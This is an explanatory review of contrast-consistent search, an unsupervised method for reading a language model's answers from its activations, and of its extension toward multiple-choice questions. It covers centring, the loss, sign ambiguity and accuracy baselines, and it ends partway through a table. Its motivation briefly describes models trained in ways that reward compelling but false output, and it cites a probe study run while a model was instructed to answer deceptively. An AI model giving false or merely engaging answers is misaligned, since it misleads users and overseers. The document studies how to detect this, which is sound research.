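# Contrast-consistent search as an unsupervised truth probe, and its extension to multiple-choice questions

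## Background: finding a model's answer in its activations without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) recovers answers to questions from a language model's internal computations, without any examples of correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced it for questions with two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" or "Is 22+59=237?". The method runs the model on each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", so exactly one of the two texts is true. A small classifier then learns to give the texts probabilities of being true that add up to 1, with one clearly higher than the other. Many standard tests of language models offer four options, however, and extending CCS to them takes some work.

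### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate the computation with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model first converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers in sequence. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs each token's list through a small neural network. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the list at the final token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

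A model's activation at a given token and layer is a list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model tested in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Even a short sentence therefore produces hundreds of activations, and a researcher has to pick one. Most pick the final token because information flows only forward through the text, so only that token can draw on all of it. The choice of layer is less settled. Burns and colleagues use the last layer by default but get better results from middle layers in some models, and *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy at telling true statements from false ones peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

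A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition, compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They take readings without changing the network, since training updates only the probe's own weights. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this line of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers mostly looked for linguistic properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Predicting whether a statement is true is more ambitious than predicting these properties.

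The usual choice is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ the sigmoid function. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, large positive totals into values near 1, and large negative totals into values near 0. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the probe had weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0. A statement with activation (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 2.5 and a probability of about 0.92. One with activation (−0.5, 1) gets a total of −2 and a probability of about 0.12.

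Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a statement lies. A direction separates true from false statements if the true ones lie mostly toward one end and the false ones mostly toward the other. None of the 4,096 numbers has to represent truth by itself.

Such directions exist, at least for simple facts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found clear linear separation between true and false factual statements in sufficiently large models, and their probes often carried over from one dataset to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether the probes had picked up on wording by comparing them with classifiers that have access only to the words of each statement. In one transfer test, the probes were trained on plain and negated statements about the locations of cities, then tested on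 negated statements about Spanish–English translations. The published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.50, which is chance. In another comparison, probes trained on "larger than" statements got only 7 percent of "smaller than" statements right on the smaller model and 55 percent on the larger. At 7 percent accuracy, the direction still separates the statements, but with true and false reversed.

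Poulis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal inside a single model. From layer 4 onward, their probes almost perfectly separated true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false statements of the same form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes ranked nearly every true statement below the false ones in layers 4 to 10, and recovered only in the middle layers. It is therefore safer to say that a probe finds a direction separating particular statements at a particular layer than to say it finds the model's truth direction.

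*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way that a network trained only to predict the next token could develop a linear representation of truth. In the paper's data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so telling them apart improves the prediction of later text. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and then, over a much longer period, developed a linear separation between true and false statements. The paper's experiments on full-sized pretrained models fit this account, though such representations may well develop in other ways too.

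### Why do without labels?

Marks and Tegmark used supervised training for their probes, as did Poulis and colleagues, so every training statement had a label. For the basic city statements, Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 examples, half of them true, and adjusted the weights until the probe's probabilities matched the labels as closely as possible. Unsupervised training has no labels, so it needs another criterion for adjusting the weights.

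Burns and colleagues wanted to do without labels because the ways developers train language models can reward false output. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot rewarded for engagement may learn to produce text that is compelling but false. Human ratings don't fully solve this, because raters reward what looks true to them, and on a hard enough question they can't tell what is true. Since the problem comes from the training objectives, Burns and colleagues expect that larger models alone won't fix it. But information about what is true is useful for many tasks, including predicting text, so the same training may leave good information about it in the activations even when the output is wrong.

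Some evidence for that last step comes from outside the work on CCS. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) compares a model's written estimates of economic statistics with those of a linear model fitted to its activations. The linear model was often more accurate, especially for less common statistics, even when trained on a few dozen labelled examples.

That result still needed labels, which are unavailable for the questions where people would most like help. One could train a probe on questions that people can check and then apply it to questions they can't, but many properties coincide with truth on the checkable questions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of "true and easily verifiable online". A probe for that property would look perfect in training but go wrong on the questions people can't check. Even a modest increase in difficulty can make a supervised probe fail. Poulis and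 colleagues trained one on statements about how many of two listed cities lie in a given country, and tested it on lists of five. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, was 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82, so there was a usable direction that the first probe had missed.

CCS trains a probe using logical constraints instead of labels. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way, which must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. If a probe gave both statements a probability of 0.9, we could tell that it was wrong about at least one of them without knowing the answer. Burns and colleagues base their training objective on this kind of constraint, assuming that few features of a text other than its truth will satisfy it. This assumption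 is open to challenge, since other features can satisfy the constraint too.

CCS needs no labels, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone must still construct a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. That person must know what the possible answers are, but doesn't need to know which one is right.

### Information, use and belief

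Burns and colleagues describe their goal as finding "latent knowledge". An accurate probe supports the narrower claim that the activations contain enough information for an outside classifier to recover the answer more often than guessing would.

A model's activations can reveal the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials where a model chose the wrong candidate out of about 50, and trains a linear probe on the final-layer activations to identify the right one. In one setting, the probe succeeded 73.9 percent of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

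Other results are much weaker. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations help to predict whether a model's answer is wrong when the predictor already has the signals available from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised AUROC by about 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. That paper describes correctness as "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

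Both studies predict whether the model's own answer is right, rather than whether a statement supplied by someone else is true, so they don't count directly against CCS. They do suggest that one shouldn't assume every model has many hidden answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that, on standard tests, they could predict a model's correctness about as well from another model's activations as from its own. Some of what a probe picks up may therefore be information about the question that any competent model would encode.

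A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation of probing, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished and nothing in the procedure links what the probe finds to what the model does with it. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark did this and got models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

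Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with a truth probe's weights and by how strongly the model's True/False output responded to it. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing shared features flipped the model's output on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. So this probe used some features that drive the output, but most of the features it weighted heavily had little effect.

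Belief requires still more. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a simple argument that models have beliefs: they can correctly name the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper then distinguishes belief from other internal states by its standard of correctness, under which a belief is defective if it isn't true.

Herrmann and Levinstein give four requirements for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to do well. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out as true and rephrasing makes no difference. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. CCS trains for part of coherence, and a test against known answers can establish accuracy. Neither shows that the representation works the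 same way across subjects or that the model uses it. Most of the evidence on CCS concerns whether the activations contain information about the correct answer. That information is enough for picking the right option on a test, but much more is needed to call the result the model's own view.

### When the method can work

Burns and colleagues state that CCS depends on there being a direction that separates true from false inputs well enough for a supervised probe on the same activations to reach high accuracy. They say this requires that the model can evaluate whether an input is true, and that it actually does so when it processes the input. They add that it isn't clear when these two conditions hold.

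The second condition matters because a model may be able to check a sum and still not check it, if the result makes no difference to the next token. The wording of the prompt may affect whether it does. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the probes from the two versions pointed in almost unrelated directions. The question also helped some probes generalise. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts with bare statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included the question. One plausible explanation is that the question prompts an evaluation that otherwise doesn't happen, or happens differently.

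A model's capability is just as hard to isolate. Probes in the same study did well on single-step sums and much worse on equations such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". But Poulis and colleagues didn't examine whether the models could answer these questions in their output, so a low score could mean that the model can't do the calculation, didn't do it, or stores the result in a form that a linear probe can't detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of false outputs whose activations largely overlap with those of factual ones. Where they overlap, a better training objective can't help a probe tell them apart.

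A supervised probe is the natural way to check both conditions together, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling for CCS. It needs labels, so it can only be used on questions whose answers people already have.

One comparison is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, because if "Yes" is false then "No" is true. Burns and colleagues note that any two mutually exclusive answers will do, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review, but leave questions with more than two answers to future work. With options A to D, ruling out A leaves three candidates. Three of the four completed texts are false, possibly for different reasons, and the model has to evaluate all four well enough to distinguish the true one. What has to change in the method and its checks when a question has four options instead of two?

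## Building the probe for questions with two answers

Burns and colleagues write two texts for each question, record the model's activation at the end of each, subtract the average effect of the answer word, and train a linear probe on what remains. Moving to four options changes some of these steps.

### From a question to two activations

A contrast pair is two texts that ask the same question, each ending with one of its two answers. In an example from Burns and colleagues, both texts ask whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. The first ends with "positive" and the second with "negative". The texts are otherwise identical, so any difference between their final activations must come from the last word and whatever the model computes from it, which may include whether the answer fits the review.

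Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 phrasings of the question for each dataset. Two of their datasets had more than two categories, with four topics for news stories in one and 14 for encyclopedia entries in the other. For these they kept the correct topic, drew one wrong topic at random, and offered the two in random order as "choice 1" and "choice 2", so each question still had only two possible answers.

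The next step is to run the model on each text and store a chosen layer's activation at the last token. This is straightforward for a model like GPT-J, which only predicts the next token. Models like T5 have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. When using the encoder, Burns and colleagues had to give it the answer along with the question, because the question alone would have produced the same activations for both members of the pair. When using the decoder, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. They chose whichever of the two generally gave the lower training loss, so this choice needed no labels either.

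The last token can be the answer or a full stop placed after it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared probes trained on each, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Probes trained on the full stop had higher average accuracy on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another (85 percent against 71), but lower accuracy on number comparisons (91 against 100).

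Longer additions can reduce accuracy more. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer. CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while a supervised probe did not. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J's last layer mostly holds information useful for predicting the very next token, which may no longer include whether the earlier answer was true after a distracting phrase.

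### Centring: removing "Yes" and "No"

The two activations in a pair differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. The probe should pick up the difference in truth, but the difference between "Yes" and "No" is usually easier to find.

To see the problem, suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 5 if the final word is "Yes" and −5 if it is "No". The second is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. Take two questions from Burns and colleagues, "Are cats mammals?" (yes) and "Is 22+59=237?" (no). The cat question gives (5, 1) with "Yes" and (−5, −1) with "No". The arithmetic question gives (5, −1) with "Yes" and (−5, 1) with "No".

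A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the final word. It gives every "Yes" text a probability of 0.993 and every "No" text 0.007. These probabilities add up to 1 and are very confident, so they satisfy both CCS requirements, but the probe answers "Yes" to every question. A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only truth and gets both questions right. Its probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27, are less confident, so training would select the first probe.

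Centring fixes this. Burns and colleagues compute the average activation of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, and of all the "No" texts, μ⁻, and subtract each average from its own side:

h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺

h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

In the example, the averages are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them turns the cat pair into (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the sum pair into (0, −1) and (0, 1), so only the difference in truth remains. In general, after centring, the weighted totals w·h̃⁺ and w·h̃⁻ each average zero over the training questions for any weights w, so no linear probe can put all the "Yes" texts on one side and all the "No" texts on the other.

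Subtracting two separate averages is important because the average of all four texts in the example is (0, 0), and subtracting that would change nothing.

Centring removes only the average effect of the answer word. If the effect of "Yes" on the activation varies between questions, some of it remains. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the difference between the two sides as only "partly removed".

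Centring can also remove the truth signal if one answer is right much more often than the other. If "Yes" had been right for both questions, every "Yes" text would have been (5, 1), and subtracting the average, also (5, 1), would have left (0, 0). A less extreme imbalance weakens the signal. If "Yes" is right for nine questions in ten, the truth number averages 0.8 on the "Yes" side, so a correct "Yes" ends up at 0.2 and an incorrect one at −1.8. The signs are still right, but a little noise could push a correct "Yes" below zero.

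Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing the two answers in each dataset, which requires labels. For questions in the "choice 1 or choice 2" format, shuffling the order of the options balances the answers without labels, because each position is then correct about half the time.

They also centred the activations separately for each phrasing of the question, since the phrasing itself affects them. They then divided the activations by a number based on the activations' average length, a step they describe as less essential. Farquhar and colleagues instead divide each component of an activation by that component's standard deviation, as does *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024).

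How much the scale matters depends on the training settings. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of problems in the code that Burns and colleagues published, warns that scaling "matters a lot" with even slight regularisation, which pushes the weights to stay small. This makes sense because the probe needs large weights to turn small activations into confident probabilities, and regularisation discourages large weights.

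### The loss

The probe applies the same linear map and sigmoid to both sides:

p⁺ = σ(w·h̃⁺ + b)

p⁻ = σ(w·h̃⁻ + b)

Here p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ is the probability that the "No" text is true. Both use the same weights w and constant b. Burns and colleagues note that nonlinear probes can work too.

Exactly one of the two texts is true, so p⁺ should equal 1 − p⁻. The consistency term is the squared gap between them:

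consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability:

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The loss for a question is the sum of the two terms, and training minimises its average over all the questions. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. A probability of 0.2 for "No" implies 0.8 for "Yes", so the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the loss is 0.05. The table compares this with other possible outputs. Its last column is the probe's overall probability for "Yes", which is the average of the probability it gives "Yes" and one minus the probability it gives "No".

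| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Prediction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could get a perfect score by setting its weights and constant to zero, which gives every text a probability of 0.5. That would score better than the informative probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. With the confidence term alone, a probe could score well by giving every text a probability near 0, using zero weights and a very negative constant. Each term penalises the other's useless solution, so together they favour a probability near 1 for one answer and near 0 for the other.

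A probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same probability k has a loss of k² + (2k − 1)². This loss is 0.25 at k = 0.5, but Roger points out that it is smallest at k = 0.4, where it is 0.2. A trained probe therefore has to get its loss below 0.2, not just below 0.25.

It's odd that the best constant lies below 0.5, since nothing about the problem favours low probabilities over high ones. Farquhar and colleagues traced this to the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. They replaced it with a symmetric version:

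symmetric confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this version, 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good constants. The original confidence term also treats informative outputs asymmetrically. The pair (0.9, 0.2) and its mirror image (0.1, 0.8) miss consistency by the same amount, but the original term is 0.04 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second. The symmetric term is 0.01 for both. Schouten and Bloem also use the symmetric version.

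### What the confidence term does in practice

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. If that were its only purpose, one could drop the term and prevent that output another way, which Schouten and Bloem tried.

Schouten and Bloem note that a probe without a constant can output 0.5 on every training text in two ways. Its weights can all be zero, or they can point in a direction along which the training activations don't vary. Such directions always exist when the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts. Schouten and Bloem ruled out the first case by fixing the length of the weight vector at 1, and the second by removing the directions without variation from the data. They then trained with the consistency term alone on five datasets where ordinary CCS had worked well.

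It didn't help. On statements about the locations of cities, accuracy averaged 67 percent with both routes closed, against 99 percent for ordinary CCS. On film reviews it was 58 percent against 87. Dropping the consistency term instead did much less harm, with 98 percent on cities and 81 percent on film reviews. (Their probe had no constant and their activations were centred, so it couldn't simply give every text a probability near 0.)

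The confidence term pulls the probe toward directions of high variance. A probability near 0 or 1 requires a large total, positive or negative, and a weight vector of fixed length can produce large totals only if it points in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on the film reviews by comparing the learned weights with the directions of greatest variance in the activations. Probes trained only for confidence pointed strongly toward the first of these directions, while probes trained only for consistency hardly pointed along any of them.

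This matters because consistency is easy to achieve where little is happening. By the symmetry of the sigmoid, and leaving out the constant, p⁺ = 1 − p⁻ holds exactly when

w·h̃⁺ = −w·h̃⁻

The two texts must lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. In a direction where all the activations are close to zero, every pair nearly meets this condition, so meeting it is uninformative. Schouten and Bloem conclude that the sum w·h̃⁺ + w·h̃⁻ should be small relative to the variation along that direction. The confidence term achieves this only roughly, because it always favours high variance, even when the difference between true and false is a minor source of variation. A linear probe trained with this loss will tend to find a prominent difference within the pairs, but whether that difference is truth has to be tested empirically.

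### Reading off the answer

After training, there are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes": p⁺ directly, and 1 − p⁻ from the other text. Training only encourages them to agree, so Burns and colleagues take the average:

prediction = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

For 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. A prediction above 0.5 means "Yes" and one below 0.5 means "No".

The prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻, so the probe picks the answer with the higher probability. Because the sigmoid always increases and both sides share the constant b, this is the same as checking whether w·h̃⁺ is greater than w·h̃⁻. Changing b would therefore change the probabilities without changing which answer the probe picks.

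A probe can give the right answer with incoherent probabilities. If it gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.7, it rates both as probably true, and the consistency term is high, at 0.36. The prediction is 0.6, so the answer is still "Yes". Roger found that on questions outside the training set, probes often rated both texts true or both false yet ranked them correctly. A prediction of 0.6 does not mean the answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to make.

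### The training recipe

Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest) and used 60 percent for training and the rest for testing. They then trained the probe as follows:

1. Choose random starting weights and scale them to a total length of 1.
2. Minimise the loss for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01.
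3. Repeat from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

An optimiser adjusts weights step by step to reduce a loss, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Training is fast because the probe is small and the activations have to be computed only once.

Training is repeated from different random starts because the runs don't all reach the same minimum of the loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss requires no labels, but it hides how much the runs differ, so Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their random starts. Averaging the weights of several runs would be a bad idea because two equally good runs can have opposite weights, which would cancel out.

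By default, AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which is known as weight decay. Roger found that turning it off made the loss on test questions much worse and reduced accuracy somewhat, which suggests that the probe overfits its training questions without weight decay. That isn't surprising when a probe with thousands of weights learns from a few hundred questions. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless set weight decay to zero, and they used a smaller learning rate of 0.001 for the largest of their three models. Two studies that report "CCS" may therefore have trained rather different probes.

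Bugs in the released code could affect attempts to repeat the original experiments. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, the version on GitHub lacked the sigmoid in its linear probe, so the outputs weren't probabilities. A separate release had fewer problems, but it normalised the activations before splitting them into training and test questions, so some information about the test questions leaked into training. It also included the constant b in the random starting vector, which is described as "weird" in the list.

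*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintained software package with the original method and an enhanced version. The enhanced version replaces Adam, the family of optimisers that includes AdamW, with LBFGS. LBFGS uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the loss curves, so it can take better steps and finish sooner. It suits a small probe whose whole training set fits into a single step. The package can also train supervised probes on the same activations for comparison, and a faster closed-form alternative to CCS.

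### Which side means true?

The loss does not guarantee that a high probability means "true", although the examples so far have assumed it does. If we reverse the sign of every weight and of the constant, each probability p becomes 1 − p. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the prediction for "Yes" drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question, but its consistency term and symmetric confidence term are unchanged.

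The original confidence term can differ slightly between the two probes, as it does here, but only because it favours low probabilities, so the difference can't be used to tell which probe is right. The trained probe therefore sorts the answers into two groups, and other information is needed to determine which group is the true one. Researchers call this the sign ambiguity.

Burns and colleagues chose between the two labellings by scoring both on the test questions and reporting the better one. Roger points out that this takes one bit of information from the test labels. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, likewise note that training is unsupervised but the accuracy figures depend on labels.

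Using one bit to choose the better labelling barely helps a probe that guesses at random. With 400 test questions and a coin flip for each, it raises the expected score from 50 percent to about 52. But a real probe's answers aren't independent, so the gain can be much larger. A direction that happens to follow some strong feature of the text might get 30 percent right, and under this convention it scores 70. No accuracy reported this way can fall below 50 percent, so 50 percent is too low a baseline for judging the method.

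*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) still follows this convention. It reports CCS accuracy for the better of the two directions and the best layer, so it uses labels to choose both the sign and the layer.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) handles the sign more cleanly. It tests the probe on a separate labelled set and reverses the probe's weights if the AUROC is below 0.5. This set has the same kind of questions as the training data, even when the test questions are of another kind. The check means the method isn't fully unsupervised, but a handful of easy labelled questions would be enough, provided that the same side still means "true" on the hard ones. That isn't guaranteed, because Poulis and colleagues found layers in which a probe's direction reversed between plain and negated statements.

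### Settling the sign with "and" and "or"

Burns and colleagues also describe a method that could in principle settle the sign without any labels. Suppose the probe has put "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" into different groups. If the grouping is right, one statement is true and the other is false, though we don't yet know which. Joining them with "and" gives a statement that must be false, so whichever group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining them with "or" gives a statement that must be true, which provides a second check.

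Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, put conjunctions to use in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

The remedy works only if the model evaluates compound statements and the probe's direction carries over to them. *CCS on compound sentences* provides some evidence on this. The experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and joined pairs of candidate answers with "and" or "or". Probes trained on single answers then classified the combined ones. For Llama 3 70B, they got 76 percent right on single answers, 75 percent on "and" and 61 percent on "or". Results for Llama 2 70B were similar, at 76, 75 and 64 percent. Supervised probes reached about 97 percent in every case, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to classify the answers.

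"And" seems good enough for the remedy, which needs only one bit. A majority vote over many conjunctions would settle that bit even if a quarter of the individual results were wrong, as long as the errors weren't systematic. The poor result for "or" may also matter less than it seems. The write-up suggests that models struggle with "or" because it is ambiguous: it can include or exclude the case where both parts are true. In the remedy exactly one part is true, so the combined statement is true on either reading.

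However, untrained random probes in the same experiments averaged between 55 and 65 percent, when they should average 50 if nobody adjusts their sign. This suggests that the scores use the better of the two labellings. If so, a score of 75 percent on "and" shows that the direction separates true conjunctions from false ones. It does not show that the same side means "true" for both conjunctions and single statements, as the remedy requires.

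Centring is also a problem because the conjunctions in the remedy are all false by design, so "No" is always the right answer. Centring them as a separate set would subtract the signal the remedy depends on, just as it did in the earlier example where "Yes" was right for both questions. One could reuse the averages from the original questions, but the compound wording may shift the activations differently. Mixing equal numbers of "and" and "or" statements would balance the answers, but the remedy would then rely partly on the probe's weaker results for "or".

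CCS-Lib's enhanced version handles the sign differently, using Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's total by one learned number and adds another before applying the sigmoid. A negative multiplier reverses the probe. Laurito and colleagues say that this avoids the sign ambiguity, but a loss that is equal for a probe and its reverse can't determine the multiplier's sign. Platt scaling usually fits the two numbers to labelled examples.

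## Judging the two-answer probe: accuracy, baselines and stability

In the original experiments, CCS did somewhat better than the models' own answers and much worse than a supervised probe. Later comparisons, including one with untrained probes, make this result look less impressive.

### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets. The datasets covered film and product reviews, topics of news stories and encyclopedia entries, whether one text follows from another (RTE) or answers a question (QNLI), story endings, causes and effects of everyday events (COPA), yes-or-no questions, and physical common sense. With about nine phrasings per dataset, the main averages cover roughly 180,000 test predictions.

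Burns and colleagues' main baseline was zero-shot accuracy, or how often the answer the model gives the higher probability is right when the prompt contains no examples. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated the baseline by moving the cut-off until each answer was chosen half the time. This raised accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. Like centring, the calibration relies on the two answers being right equally often. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are built to fill in missing words and can't easily answer questions as they stand, so Burns and colleagues used versions with extra training on judging whether one text follows from another, and took the answer from those judgements.

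The supervised probe used as an accuracy ceiling concatenates the two activations in a pair into one input, so it has separate weights for each, while CCS applies the same weights to both.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
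| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

On average, CCS beat the zero-shot baseline by 4 points and fell 12.5 points short of the ceiling. These averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across phrasings of the same task, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot.

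Much of the 4-point average gain comes from T5, on which CCS gained 12.7 points. Without T5 the average gain is under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS lost 2.2. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from the choice of test questions at no more than 0.8 points, so the average gain is unlikely to be sampling noise. But that estimate doesn't cover the choice of models, and such different results across five models are weak evidence of how CCS would perform on another.

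The comparison also slightly favours CCS, because only CCS was scored using whichever of two labellings gave the higher accuracy on each test set. This helps most where accuracy is close to 50 percent, as it was on GPT-J.

### Does CCS only recover the model's output?

If CCS only recovered what the model was about to output, there would be little point in probing. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting seven absurd questions and answers before each prompt to mislead the model, including one that places the 1992 Olympics on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the false answers in its output while its activations still encoded the right ones.

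As hoped, the prefix with incorrect answers lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but not the accuracy of CCS, which rose slightly from 82.1 to 83.8. The prefix had little effect on the other models' zero-shot accuracy, which fell by at most 2.8 points and rose on RoBERTa and GPT-J. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was strange, and not because it was imitating falsehoods. On film reviews, the prefix filled the list of UnifiedQA's most probable next tokens with words and numbers unrelated to sentiment.

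The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. CCS was robust with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, but with activations from the decoder, which produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, nearly as large a drop as the zero-shot baseline's. So the experiment shows that some activations keep their information when an odd prompt disturbs the output. It doesn't show that CCS can catch a model that misleads on purpose, and Burns and colleagues say they didn't test deception.

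A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS can be more accurate than the model's output. Burns and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa without the extra training and put "positive" or "negative" before the review instead of after it, so the model's prediction at the last token had no obvious connection to the sentiment. CCS still classified 93.7 percent of Amazon product reviews correctly, against 71.6 percent for a method that read the answer from the output. This was a single dataset on an easy task.

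Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. In most cases, it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset's own questions. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across datasets, slightly above the 71.2 percent average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned to detect positive reviews could not transfer this well to questions about physics or story endings.

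Burns and colleagues centred each dataset separately and scored each test set using whichever labelling of the probe's two sides gave higher accuracy. The transfer results therefore support a shared direction across tasks, but they don't show that one could train a probe, fix which side means "true", and apply it to a single new question of another kind.

### Random probes

Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, but a probe with random weights can do much better. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* measured this on five datasets by averaging the accuracy of ten random weight vectors. It also reports results for a method that uses the top principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction along which those differences vary most.

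| Activations | Random (%) | CCS (%) | Top principal component (%) | Supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
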